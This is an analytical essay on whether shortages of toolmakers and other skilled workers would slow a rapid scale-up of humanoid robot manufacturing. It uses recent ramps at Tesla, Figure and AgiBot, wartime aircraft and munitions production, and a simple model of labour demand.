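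October is between five and six months after the last Model S, slightly less than the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière allow for converting an American car plant. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports from the results call that Tesla had installed most, but not all, of a line meant to make a million robots a year. Musk said it would take at least another year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week, because parts of the design were still changing. An Optimus engineer said these included the hand and some custom gears. Musk also wanted to be sure that a robot wouldn't wear out after a month, and he didn't expect to deliver any to other companies until around the end of 2027.

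Even this supposedly slow schedule implies rapid growth. If "several hundred" means 300 a week, reaching 20,000 within a year takes six doublings, or one every two months. Musk's schedules deserve some scepticism, since he wanted 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 and reached that rate the following summer. If the robots take twice as long as he thinks, output would still double every four months, far faster than the yearly doublings in most of the forecasts.

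### Why new parts slow a ramp

Musk has given two explanations for slow starts, with different implications for skilled labour. The first, from January 2026, is that a production ramp's speed is inversely proportional to the number of new parts and steps (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts 'agonizingly slow' Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). In April he told investors that Optimus had more than 10,000 unique parts, and that production would move "as fast as the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among them.

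Under the January rule, a robot with 10,000 new parts takes a hundred times as long to ramp up as one with 100. The April rule is much kinder. Suppose that the delays are independent and random, with an average of one week per part (and, to keep the mathematics simple, an exponential distribution). If people work on all the parts at once, the expected wait for the last of n parts is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n weeks

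This gives 5.2 weeks for 100 parts and 9.8 weeks for 10,000. A hundred times as many new parts doesn't even double the wait.

But the April rule only works if there are enough people to deal with every part at the same time. If 100 teams split the 10,000 parts and each dealt with its share one part at a time, the average team would need 100 weeks. A single team would need 10,000 weeks. A company should therefore expect roughly the January rule when skilled people are scarce, and the April rule when they are plentiful.

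Tesla's troubles look more like the April rule. The hand was holding up production in 2025 and was still the main hardware problem in October 2026, whereas a queue for toolmakers would probably have delayed hundreds of unrelated parts. But this is weak evidence, since executives tell investors about the worst part and not the other 400. Problems with the hand might also be hiding a queue for toolmakers that would appear once Tesla solved them.

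The number of new parts also depends on who is making the robot. On the second-quarter call, in a transcript from AllMind (2026), Musk said that electric car makers could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but that Optimus had no supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* reports that Chinese competitors can get actuators and precision motors from companies that supply smartphone makers. These suppliers have their own toolmakers and setters, so a Chinese robot maker can use a good deal of skilled labour without hiring it.

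### Figure's four months

Figure went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. That is about 4.6 doublings, or one doubling every 26 days. No forecast in this field assumes growth that fast, and Figure achieved it with human managers and engineers.

Figure describes one robot an hour as a cycle time it has demonstrated, which is different from a rate sustained for months. Running day and night at that rate, the line would take about 15 days to make the roughly 350 robots Figure had delivered by April 2026, so Figure must have built most of them more slowly. A full year at that rate would yield 8,760 robots, fewer than the 12,000 a year for which Figure designed its first line.

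The 120 days also leave out the months Figure had already spent on its manufacturing process and on redesigning the robot's parts for moulds. They cover only the last, and perhaps easiest, part of the hand-built stage, since Figure's engineers and toolmakers had presumably done much of the one-off work by the time it was making one robot a day.

The way Figure organised the work is more relevant to the second premise. It has more than 150 networked workstations running its own factory software, and has made over 9,000 actuators of more than ten types on its lines. A workshop that relied on all-round craftsmen to build a few hundred robots wouldn't need anything like this. Figure evidently paid to divide up the work long before its output could justify the cost, because it expected to make thousands of robots later. A volume threshold based on the first year's output would not have predicted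 this investment. Companies with patient investors can simplify work for novices as soon as they expect high volume.

Figure doesn't say how many people work at those stations or what training they have. If one person worked at each of 150 stations, making a robot an hour would take 150 hours of labour per robot. Agility's plan for RoboFab, with 500 people making 10,000 robots a year, comes to about 100 hours per robot if each person works 2,000 hours a year. The estimates are close enough to be believable. But some of Figure's stations may be automatic, and others may need experienced technicians, so we can't infer much about skill from the total.

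Figure's main difficulties during the ramp were low yields, slow production steps and bad parts from suppliers. The robots created more skilled work after they left the line. Figure has set up a field service system, made special repair tools and organised recalls. When a robot fails in use, engineers may revise the hardware, and a revised part can need a new mould or fixture. A fast ramp therefore spreads toolmakers' work over more robots but doesn't end the demand for them.

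### AgiBot and Agility

AgiBot, based in Shanghai, has made more humanoids than any American company. It began mass production of two models in 2025 and deployed more than 5,000 robots, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). By September 2026 it had made 20,000 in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up supply chains and quality control were "entirely separate challenges". AgiBot may have said this to promote itself, but Tesla's history supports the claim.

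AgiBot's share of world shipments fell from 43 percent in the first half of the year to 28.8 percent in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The third-quarter share works out at about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than in an average quarter of the first half, while the industry as a whole grew quickly. Competitors may have taken AgiBot's customers, or its factories may have reached a limit. A shortage of experienced assemblers is also possible, but there is little public information about how many people build AgiBot's robots or how much of the assembly is automatic.

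Small humanoids make up much of AgiBot's and Unitree's volume. 杨 describes AgiBot's X2 and Unitree's G1 as the leading products in this part of the market, which serves mainly entertainment, research and education. Selling simpler robots is a sensible way to avoid Tesla's problem, because a company can finalize the design, order tooling and start production without waiting for a human-level hand.

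It also limits how far AgiBot's success counts against the slow-start argument, since the first robots in an industrial explosion would need good hands. There is some evidence that Chinese makers can produce more useful models in quantity. AgiBot's larger G2 works on production lines for electronics and car parts. UBTECH, which sells mostly to car and electronics manufacturers, shipped about a thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026 and raised its 2026 target for Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. If UBTECH meets that target, it will be a better precedent for robots that build robots than the mass production of dancing robots.

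Agility is the hardest case to interpret. Its Digit robots work in customers' warehouses and at a Toyota plant in Ontario. It opened a 60,000-square-foot training centre for robots in Fremont in July 2026, and AGCO, a maker of farm equipment, plans to start using Digits in its Kansas factory in 2027. Yet Denain and Rivière estimate that Agility's factory, RoboFab, runs at no more than a twentieth of its planned rate. Agility could be short of orders, parts or people, and its public announcements don't show which.

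### Sorting the delays by cause

The table sets out what the public record supports for each company.

| Delay | Too few skilled workers? | Unfinished design? | Weak suppliers? | Lack of demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2025 | No direct evidence | Yes, mainly the hand | Unclear | No, Tesla wanted thousands for itself |
| Tesla, 2026 | Possible, given the misaligned parts and transferred staff | Yes: hand, custom gears, durability | Yes, quality fell short at volume | No |
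| Figure, up to April 2026 | Possible, as part of the low yields | Partly, from faults found in use | Yes, Figure had to fix this first | No sign of it |
| AgiBot, third quarter of 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possible |
| Agility | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possible |

Most of the delays that have been explained came from unfinished designs and weak suppliers. A lack of buyers has hardly delayed Tesla, which plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Figure also has a use for robots it can't sell, since it keeps many of its robots for research and data collection.

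The columns overlap, however, which makes skilled labour look less important than it may be. When a supplier delivers gears outside their tolerance, the cause might be a poor drawing, an old grinder or the lack of a good machine setter, but the robot maker will record all of these as a supplier problem. An unfinished design also creates work for toolmakers, since each new version of a finger needs altered tools. The first premise is therefore better supported than shipment totals suggest, because a company can build ten thousand robots and still be redesigning the hand.

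The opposite mistake is also possible. Parts that don't line up may look like the work of inexperienced assemblers when the cause is that the designer specified tolerances no supplier could hold.

Separating the causes would require data on how long each company's tooling orders waited for a free toolmaker, how many skilled jobs it couldn't fill, and how much production it lost as a result. Companies rarely publish these figures. Tesla's transfers are the closest available evidence on staffing, but they are ambiguous. Tesla may have moved people from the Model Y because it couldn't hire enough experienced workers, or just because it already had suitable people on site. Battery packs were the main limit on Tesla's car output at the time, so lending out a few dozen people may have reduced that output very little.

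Tesla's spending provides a rough check on whether a shortage of toolmakers caused the problem with the hand. Its capital spending across all its businesses reached almost $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If a few hundred more toolmakers could have solved the problem, Tesla could have paid for them several times over. It still had the problem in October, which is fairly good evidence that the design was the cause. But twenty such companies couldn't all outbid one another, so these ramps can't show whether there would be enough toolmakers for a much larger expansion.

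### How long the hand-built stage lasts

Someone who expects a slow start can point to Tesla. It had money, an existing car plant, experienced production staff and a chief executive who considered the robot his most important product. He hoped to build 10,000 robots in 2025, but Tesla may not reach full production before 2028. Almost all the problems were in the new parts, as the argument predicts, and Tesla assigned experienced people to the work.

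Someone who expects a fast start can point to Figure, which increased its production rate 24-fold in four months, and to AgiBot, which went from a few thousand robots to 20,000 in less than a year. They could argue that there is a hand-built stage but it lasts only months, a delay that would hardly matter if production then doubled every year.

The two readings differ mostly in their starting points. Figure's 120 days begin with a settled design and a working factory, while Tesla's years include the search for a design. The fast reading seems to me the better guide to how quickly a company can go from its first good robot to its ten-thousandth, and the slow one to how long it takes to develop a good robot at all. An industrial explosion that copied an existing robot would start where Figure's 120 days did. One that relied on a radically new design, like the factories in *AI 2027*, would first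 have to work through design problems like Tesla's trouble with the hand.

Human organisations ran all of these production ramps, so AI might shorten the design stage considerably. It could propose and simulate more hand designs, and trace faults to a supplier sooner. Testing for wear is harder to speed up. By running a hundred robot hands day and night, a company can learn in a month what a single-shift factory would learn in three, but it has to make the hands first, and some faults appear only after longer use.

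None of these records measures robots building robots. Tesla and Figure both plan to use robots on their own production lines, according to Counterpoint. But the Optimus robots in Tesla's factories do specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas, and people still build almost all of the robots.

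## How wartime industry coped with too few skilled workers

Between 1940 and 1944, the weight of aircraft that American factories built in a year rose 45-fold, doubling about every nine months, in an industry that had assembled its planes largely by hand. Forecasters have good reason to cite this as proof that output can grow fast, but what it shows about the need for skill is less obvious. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history, the aircraft workforce grew perhaps 16-fold over the same years, and manufacturers had no serious trouble finding enough workers. Their great difficulty was finding enough skilled ones. They managed by giving most of the work to novices, as British industry had done in the First World War.

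### Dilution in British shell factories

British employers split skilled jobs so that new workers could do most of the work, while skilled workers made the tools and set up the machines. The British called this dilution.

For example, a skilled turner shaping the outside of an artillery shell on a lathe would choose the cutting tools, set up the lathe, judge each cut and measure the result. Under dilution, a setter mounted the tools and set stops to keep them from cutting too deep. The new worker loaded a rough steel forging, worked the levers and checked the diameter with a gauge. Toolmakers made the gauges and cutters in a separate toolroom. The job still depended on skill, but the setter and toolmakers supplied it in advance for thousands of shells at a time.

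In November 1916 a minister told Parliament that the number of women at Woolwich Arsenal, a state munitions works in London, had risen from 125 at the start of the war to more than 18,000 (Hansard, 1916). The shipping company Cunard ran a shell factory where over three-quarters of the 1,000 staff were women, most of them new to factory work. The women operated all the lathes, and according to the Western Front Association's *The Munitionette's First Heavy Shell*, the factory was the first to make 6-inch and 8-inch shells entirely with female labour.

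None of this could start until the factories had suitable machines. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis's *A War of Machinery* links the early-war shell shortage to a period when the importance of machine tools was not yet fully understood. The shortage caused a political crisis, and the government responded by creating a Ministry of Munitions.

Some trades resisted dilution. The minister was answering T. Wilson, an MP who had complained that the manager of Woolwich's pattern department refused to allow it even though pattern makers were impossible to get. A pattern maker carves the wooden model that a foundry uses to shape a mould for casting metal. The manager may have been protecting the trade, as the shipbuilders' union on the Clyde was when it opposed dilution, according to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *Munitionettes*. But the break-even arithmetic also suggests that patterns would be among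 the last things worth simplifying, because a pattern shop might make a given pattern only once, while a shell factory could spread the cost of a gauge over a hundred thousand shells.

### Skilled workers and machine tools in the United States

Before 1939, the American aircraft industry considered an order for 50 planes large. Highly skilled mechanics built each plane from the floor up and adjusted the parts as they went. Designers often left tolerances off the drawings because they could rely on the mechanics to know them.

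The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Speeches; Aircraft Production* (1940) includes a December 1940 estimate that final aircraft assembly plants would have to add about 190,500 workers by the following August. An earlier survey had classed 41 percent of airframe workers and 37 percent of engine workers as skilled. If those shares had held, the plants would have needed nearly 80,000 more skilled workers in ten months. The bureau doubted that they would hold, because it expected firms to promote semi-skilled workers and change their methods, which might substantially dilute existing skills.

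Employment in the industry, including suppliers, grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. If the share of skilled workers had stayed at the old level for airframe work, about 870,000 of those people would have been skilled. If the industry had kept all its pre-war skilled workers and gained no others, it would have had roughly one skilled worker for every 50 employees. The real number must lie somewhere between, because carmakers and other firms brought in their own skilled staff. Output per worker still rose, from 21 pounds of airframe accepted per employee per month in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944, although part of the early increase came from longer hours.

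Dilution worked, and on a scale that forecasters would be glad to assume for robots. But the official historians add that skilled labour became "all the more indispensable" because so many newcomers needed supervision. When conscription began to take technicians, the Army Air Forces arranged for many of them to stay in the factories. In 1943 they also released men from active service and sent them to an aircraft engine plant in New Jersey for six months, later extended to twelve.

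The new plants needed machine tools, which came from a small, specialised industry that could not easily expand. By value, American output of machine tools rose from roughly $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling about every 13 months, but demand rose faster. In the spring of 1941, four engine makers were behind on deliveries because they lacked machine tools. A bomber plant in Omaha was due to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half. The government set up a pool of common types of machine tool after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and by the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had most of what it needed.

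The shortage had therefore lasted about two years. Aircraft output still rose steeply throughout, and the official historians write that nobody can say how much production was lost to the shortage. It also came early. Machine-tool output peaked in 1942, two years before aircraft output, because factories need their machines before they can start production. A forecaster who looked only at 1944, when output was highest, would miss most of the shortage.

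Toolmakers are harder to trace than machine tools, because wartime accounts usually count them with other skilled workers. They had to make the jigs and dies for every new aircraft around the time machine-tool builders also wanted skilled metalworkers, so the shortages of toolmakers and machine tools probably made each other worse. Managers and engineers were scarce too. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 each at the end of 1943. According to one study that the official historians cite, the time needed to build up management was a principal limit on the speed of this expansion.

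People at the time disagreed about the cause of delays. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, blamed a lag in output mainly on poor management. The Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials, especially aluminium.

### Teaching one operation at a time

The official historians doubt that the new recruits could ever have learned all the skills an aircraft worker had in 1939, at least not in time. Manufacturers and vocational schools mostly taught them a single operation, such as riveting or running one type of drill, in courses that lasted weeks.

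High staff turnover made short courses even more attractive. In 1942 aircraft manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to add 1,000 to their workforce, so more than half of the recruits replaced people who had left. A company that lost a riveter could train another in three weeks, but four-year apprenticeships would have been a poor investment at that rate of turnover, even if the war had left time for them.

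Skilled workers are often bad at teaching because they leave out steps that have become automatic. To address this, Training Within Industry, a US government service founded in 1940, trained supervisors to instruct. In its ten-hour Job Instruction course, supervisors learned to break a job into steps and write down the "key points" of each step, the techniques needed to do it correctly and safely. They then showed the learner the job, had the learner do it while explaining it, and returned later to check.

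One of the service's first problems was a shortage of lens grinders, who usually took about five years to train. Its staff found that a grinder's work consisted of several separate jobs, so they gave the simpler ones to newcomers and cut the training time to months. By the end of the war, about 1.75 million people had completed the service's courses. Completing a course didn't show that someone had gained a skill, and most of those people were supervisors who already knew the work. The service helped skilled people teach others faster, but it had no way to teach a job that nobody in the plant could do.

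### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run was the most ambitious attempt to have novices build something as complicated as an aircraft. The government gave Ford the go-ahead in December 1940. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego to see how it built the B-24, then planned a factory that would build the bomber the way cars were built. According to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*, Ford's staff split the aircraft into 11 major assemblies and those into 69 smaller ones.

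Ford also had to redraw the bomber, because Consolidated's drawings were incomplete and written for experienced aircraft workers. Strategos, a consultancy that reprints Sorensen's account, counts 25,000 initial drawings for the Ford version. Another manufacturer, North American, found Ford's drawings unacceptable for its Dallas plant and redrew them. Instructions that made the work simple at one factory evidently didn't suit another building the same bomber.

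Ford had even more trouble with the dies. I. B. Holley's official procurement history, *Buying Aircraft*, quoted in swampyankee's thread on an aviation forum, records that Ford's engineers made 29,000 dies and used no more than 15,000. They had to rework about 2,400, some repeatedly. Aluminium behaves differently from steel in a press, and the dies scarred its surface. If each unused die took 50 hours to make, which is only a guess, Ford spent 700,000 toolroom hours on them, enough to occupy 350 toolmakers for a year.

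The number of tools doesn't by itself explain Ford's slow start. Boeing also tooled up heavily for the B-17, as Mishina describes, yet it got into production much sooner. Boeing's staff already knew the practical problems of building aircraft, while Ford was making permanent tooling for a product and a material that were both new to it.

The thread also reproduces a Harvard study's figures for how long each bomber plant took to deliver its fifth and its thousandth aircraft, apparently counted from the go-ahead. The last column here is the difference between the two times.

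| Plant | Months to 5th aircraft | Months to 1,000th | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, Seattle (B-17) | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| Consolidated, San Diego (B-24) | 19 | 29 | 10 |
| Douglas, Long Beach (B-17) | 14 | 31 | 17 |
| Lockheed, Burbank (B-17) | 14 | 32 | 18 |
| North American, Dallas (B-24) | 18 | 34 | 16 |
| Ford, Willow Run (B-24) | 23 | 35 | 12 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth (B-24) | 18 | 36 | 18 |
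| Douglas, Tulsa (B-24) | 23 | 43 | 20 |

Ford took as long as any plant to build its fifth bomber, but only San Diego went faster from the fifth to the thousandth. Ford's delay came during preparation, before most of its 42,000 workers had anything to assemble. By the thousandth aircraft, it still hadn't caught up with the plants in Seattle and San Diego.

Willow Run reached high output in 1944. By the spring, it was finishing a bomber every 63 minutes while the line was running, and in August the Army Air Forces accepted 428. The plant delivered its 6,000th B-24 in September and another 2,685 before production ended in May 1945. By then, the government had cut the number of plants building B-24s from five to two, keeping Willow Run, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). Ford's method succeeded, but only at a volume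 that took more than three years to reach.

### Design changes and flexible production

Ford built its tooling for a fixed design, but the Army Air Forces kept changing the bomber. Crews needed more armour, different guns or longer range, and their needs varied between theatres. Each change could require new dies from toolmakers who were already behind schedule. Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on wartime waste, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, Ford's managers told him that these changes had caused the plant's difficulties, and he was unimpressed.

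The historian Daniel Uziel, in Jalopnik's *How Detroit's Aircraft Production Dream Crashed And Burned*, explains that old-style production absorbed changes more easily because a change interrupted only part of the work, whereas on a modern line it disrupted everything. One contributor to the forum thread, who plainly dislikes Ford, calls the first 800 Ford bombers useless for combat. But the official historians agree that the company started late and needed more help from aircraft makers than it had expected.

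The Army Air Forces kept the production lines running and altered the planes afterwards. It opened the first of 28 modification centres in January 1942. Aircraft makers were too busy to run them all, so it turned to the airlines, whose maintenance shops were already used to working on one plane at a time. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, slightly more than Willow Run. Two depots in Europe had another 28,000 men, most of whom did the same work. The labour hours recorded at the bomber plants therefore understate the labour needed to produce an aircraft fit for combat. Much of the uncounted work was the varied, plane-by-plane kind that mass production was supposed to eliminate.

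Jonathan Zeitlin compared aircraft makers in Britain, the United States and Germany in *Flexibility and Mass Production at War*. He argues that Ford's methods suited warplanes poorly because designs changed so often, and that manufacturers did better when they combined high output with adaptability. These manufacturers made small parts on conveyor lines and assembled larger sections at fixed stations. Ritchie similarly concludes in a thesis, *British Military Aircraft Production 1935-1941*, that British firms improved their methods and recruited many unskilled workers but did not organise purely for mass production.

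Flexible plants also quickly cut the labour needed to build each aircraft. At San Diego, a B-24 took 24,800 hours of labour in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later. Republic cut the labour for each P-47 fighter by 59 percent over the same year. Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The engineer Mensforth, who compared British and American output in *Airframe Production* (republished in 2019), warned that many of the early official forms might be too ambiguous to use.

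A robot maker's choice between skilled workers at adaptable stations and a line of permanent dies would depend on how soon its design stopped changing. Tesla was still changing its robot's hand and some of its gears in October 2026, so it resembles the wartime aircraft makers more than a car company with a finished model. Using skilled workers might give it useful robots sooner, but it would then need those workers for longer.

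### Ukraine's drone workshops

Ukraine expanded its production of small piloted drones in almost the opposite order to Ford. Workshops and volunteers built drones by hand well before anyone had a purpose-built factory for them, and Denain and Rivière note that output still passed two million a year. They conclude that drone production can respond to a surge in demand within the first year, while production of humanoid robots has to wait for factories.

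Much of this is due to the product. A small drone is a carbon-fibre frame with four motors, a few circuit boards, a camera and a battery. It has no gearbox to align, and a volunteer can learn to solder and bolt one together from an online course. The builders bought most of the parts ready-made, largely from China, where other companies had already paid for the tooling. They also had no dies to scrap when soldiers needed a different radio or a larger battery.

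This is an exception to the rule that early production needs skilled workers, and it happened without an expensive engineering department redesigning the work. But it depends on a supply of standard parts. A humanoid maker could do something similar if it could buy good hands and joints from a catalogue, as some Chinese companies partly can. Musk, by contrast, complained that Optimus had no supply chain. Drone output also grew more slowly than anything else in Denain and Rivière's comparison of emergencies, possibly because they measured worldwide production, which was already substantial.

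### How far the wartime comparison holds

The wartime record suggests that novices can do most of the work in a fast-growing industry if the volume is high enough to justify preparing the work for them. This is a narrower claim than forecasters usually draw from that record. The preparation took skilled people a year or two, and they were scarce throughout. Whether the same would be true of robots depends on how different the circumstances are.

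The countries at war already had large toolmaking trades. American carmakers had long been the biggest buyers of machine tools and employed many of the people who knew how to use them. Britain's "shadow factories" also relied on existing skills. *Shadow factories, shallow skills?* describes them as either copies of a parent company's plant or sites run by other companies with appropriate skills. The United States might find a similar industrial expansion harder today than in 1940 because its toolmaking trade is now small. China is better placed because it already makes most of the world's humanoids and many of their parts.

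Those countries could also convert existing plants, but they did so less than people tend to assume. William Knudsen, the General Motors president who went to Washington to organise production, didn't expect carmakers to switch their specialised machines to aircraft. According to Time's *Production Fact Fancy*, he wanted their "mass-production brains" in new factories tooled for the job, and allowed a year to 18 months for those factories to start producing in quantity. When Ford took on an aircraft engine, it could use existing tools for only about a tenth of the work. The car industry's most useful contribution was its people, so a robot company that takes over a car plant today should probably care more about keeping the toolroom staff than the presses.

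Preparation before the emergency helped too. British and French orders had enlarged American aircraft factories before the US government placed its own big contracts. From 1927 the War Department also pressed for "educational orders", small production contracts that would give manufacturers practice with unfamiliar weapons. Planners worried that tooling for such products could cause serious delays, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. A government or company that expected a surge in demand for robots could do the same now by paying for tooling and trial runs before it needed the output.

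Robot makers would have an easier time than wartime factories in some respects. Conscription took young technicians just as the factories needed them, while an economy in which AI had displaced office workers would have people to spare. AI could also have helped with several of the worst delays at Willow Run. It could have redrawn the bomber much faster, and simulations like those die makers now use might have caught many of the useless dies before anyone cut them. AI might have helped most with the shortage of managers and engineers, because so much of their work was planning, scheduling and paperwork. It would have helped less at the Omaha plant, which was waiting for machine tools that other factories had yet to build.

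## How much skilled labour successive factories would need

A company that opens one robot factory needs only a tiny share of a country's toolmakers, and it can afford to outbid their present employers. This is probably the best reply to the argument that the start would be slow. Early on there are few factories, so there is little skilled work to do. The United States has about 56,700 toolmakers. If the first factory took 500 worker-years of skilled labour, and toolmakers did all of it, the work would occupy fewer than 1% of them for a year.

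The third premise, that too few people have the right skill, must therefore be about later factories. The tenth or the hundredth could run into a shortage even though the first did not. But companies would have had practice by then, and each factory would probably need less labour than the one before.

### The people available

The table gives American figures for four trades that a new robot factory would need.

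| Trade | People in the United States | Aged 55 or over | Usual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers | 36,000 to 56,700 | 53% | Four or five years |
| Machinists | 281,000 to 288,300 | 33% | Several years |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 373,000 | 31% | At least a year |
| Millwrights | 40,000 | 30% | Up to four years |

The higher figures for toolmakers and machinists are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job counts for 2025, published in October 2026. All the other numbers, including the ages, come from its household survey for 2024. Data USA's *Tool & die makers*, which uses census data, gives 49,800 toolmakers, give or take 5,500, which is between the Bureau's two figures. None of these counts is very precise, because the trade is so small that household surveys reach few of its members.

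Data USA and the household survey both show that toolmakers are old. Data USA gives an average age of 50.7, and the survey found too few toolmakers under 25 to appear in a table rounded to thousands. Machinists are younger than Fortune reported. The survey puts 53 percent of them at 45 or over, not nearly 70 percent.

Mechanics are easier to replace. They usually need at least a year of on-the-job training, while most millwrights serve an apprenticeship, according to *Industrial Machinery Mechanics and Maintenance Workers and Millwrights*, an older page of the government's careers handbook. But employers already want more of them. MyFuture's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics* reports projected growth of 13 percent between 2024 and 2034 for mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights together. A new plant also needs electricians, who are far more numerous. The Bureau of Labor Statistics'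 *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 757,220 of them.

Companies might gain machinists and toolmakers faster by keeping more of the ones they have than by training new ones. The bureau expects about 30,400 openings a year in the two trades, equal to nearly 9 percent of the workforce, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. If higher pay persuaded half of those people to stay, the trades would have about 15,000 more workers within a year. Higher pay would work better on people leaving for other jobs in mid-career than on older workers retiring in poor health.

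China almost certainly has more of these workers, since it makes most of the world's humanoids and many of their parts, but reliable counts by trade are harder to find there. Narrow specialities are hard to count in any country. The American tables, for example, have no separate category for people who scrape machine tools or spot dies, and there could be a shortage of these people even if there were enough toolmakers overall.

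### A model of demand

A simple model gives an idea of when a shortage would start. All its inputs are illustrative.

Suppose that the number of new factories doubles each period, and that skilled labour per factory falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling. If S is the skilled labour that the first factory takes and r is the learning rate as a fraction, total demand after k doublings is

D = S × [2(1 − r)]^k

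With a learning rate of 20 percent, close to that of airliner production, demand for skilled labour grows 1.6-fold each period (2 × 0.8). In the table, the first factory takes 500 worker-years.

| Doublings | New factories in the period | Worker-years per factory | Total worker-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 2 | 400 | 800 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 2,050 |
| 5 | 32 | 164 | 5,240 |
| 7 | 128 | 105 | 13,400 |
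| 9 | 512 | 67 | 34,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 54 | 55,000 |

If 50,000 worker-years are available in each period, skilled labour runs short after about 10 doublings. If only 2,000 are available, it runs short after about three. With P for the number available, the general formula is

k* = log(P / S) / log[2(1 − r)]

The figure of 500 worker-years is a round number, but it is plausible for a large plant. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant needed 29,000 dies. If each die took 50 hours to make, which is a guess, the total was about 725 worker-years, not counting the work of making fixtures and commissioning machines. A humanoid robot is smaller than a bomber and should need fewer and simpler dies.

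The supply figure of 50,000 people is about 7 percent of the American workers in the table's four trades. An industry with enough money and political support could perhaps attract that many. The figure of 2,000 is about 4 percent of toolmakers. It might represent a narrow speciality, or the toolmakers who could leave their current jobs at short notice.

Denain and Rivière estimate that 20 factories would make 10 million humanoids a year, or 500,000 each. After three doublings, eight new factories would add capacity for 4 million a year. That is within the range of 1.5 to 10 million that they consider achievable or plausible by the end of 2030, so a supply of only 2,000 skilled workers could hold back production that forecasters already expect. With 50,000 workers, the shortage would start when companies were opening about 900 factories a year, with capacity for 450 million robots a year.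 By then the industrial explosion would be well under way, and robots might have taken over the skilled work.

The next table shows how many doublings pass before skilled labour runs short, for different learning rates and supplies.

| Learning rate | 2,000 available | 10,000 available | 50,000 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
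| 30% | 4.1 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 16.4 | 25.3 |
| 50% or more | Never | Never | Never |

At a learning rate of 20 percent, having ten times as many skilled workers would delay the shortage by only about five doublings. If China had ten times the American supply, it could keep going about five years longer than the United States at one doubling a year. If the first factory took 5,000 worker-years of skilled labour instead of the assumed 500, the shortage would come about five doublings sooner.

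Learning makes a bigger difference, especially at high rates. Raising the learning rate from 20 to 40 percent more than doubles the number of doublings in every column. But the learning rate is the least certain input. The 20 percent figure comes from aircraft production, where the same people repeat the same job in the same plant. A crew that commissions a factory in Texas may never meet the crew doing the same work in Ohio, so what one crew learns may not reach the other.

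### Faster doublings and slower training

Faster growth leaves less time to do the skilled work. 50,000 skilled workers supply 50,000 worker-years per doubling if a doubling takes a year, but only 25,000 if it takes six months. At a learning rate of 20 percent, halving the doubling time brings the shortage forward by about one and a half doublings. Because each doubling also takes half as long, skilled labour would run short after about four years instead of ten.

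Training also helps less when doublings are fast, but over ten years it could matter a lot. Suppose every skilled worker always had one apprentice, so that the number of skilled workers doubled every four years, or grew by about 19 percent a year. A supply that started at 50,000 would then last for about 15 yearly doublings instead of 10, and one that started at 2,000 would last for between four and five instead of three. These estimates are generous, since nobody would qualify in the first four years and teaching takes up some of the teacher's day. Where companies could divide the work, they could do better by teaching a single operation at a time, as wartime factories did.

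Growth would slow when skilled labour ran short, but wouldn't stop. In the case with 50,000 workers, companies would be opening about 900 factories in the year the shortage began. The next year they could open about 15 percent more, because each factory would still take a little less labour than the one before. From then on, the total number of factories would grow roughly in proportion to time to the power of 1.5. This is faster than linear growth, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Without this learning, the industry would open the same number of factories every year.

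### Copying and redesigning

The main reason to expect a high learning rate is that companies could build the same factory many times. A task that a toolmaker would do once for a single factory would be repeated if a hundred factories needed it.

For example, a toolmaker polishes the mould for a robot's forearm cover by hand. If engineers and toolmakers could develop a machine to polish that particular mould in 2,000 hours, and it saved 50 hours each time, it would take 40 moulds to save as many hours as they spent developing it. The first factory needs only one or two, so the toolmaker keeps polishing. But after five doublings the industry has opened 63 factories, and the machine is worth developing. That decision depends on the number of identical factories, not on how many robots they produce.

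The second factory might need half as much skilled labour as the first, rather than a fifth less, because it can reuse so much of the first one's preparation. The labour that remains, such as die spotting, could then fall very slowly. If every factory always needed at least 50 worker-years of skilled labour, 50,000 skilled workers could open at most 1,000 factories a year.

A redesign means repeating one-off work. If every generation of factories has a new design and builders carry nothing over from the previous generation, each factory takes 500 worker-years, and a supply of 50,000 worker-years lasts for under seven doublings. That is an extreme case, and more realistically engineers would change only part of the robot. In the table below, the changed part of the work takes as much labour as it did in the first factory, and the rest gets the full benefit of learning.

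| Share of the skilled work that is new in each generation | Doublings before 50,000 workers run short |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 |
| 10% | 8.8 |
| 50% | 7.4 |
| All | 6.6 |

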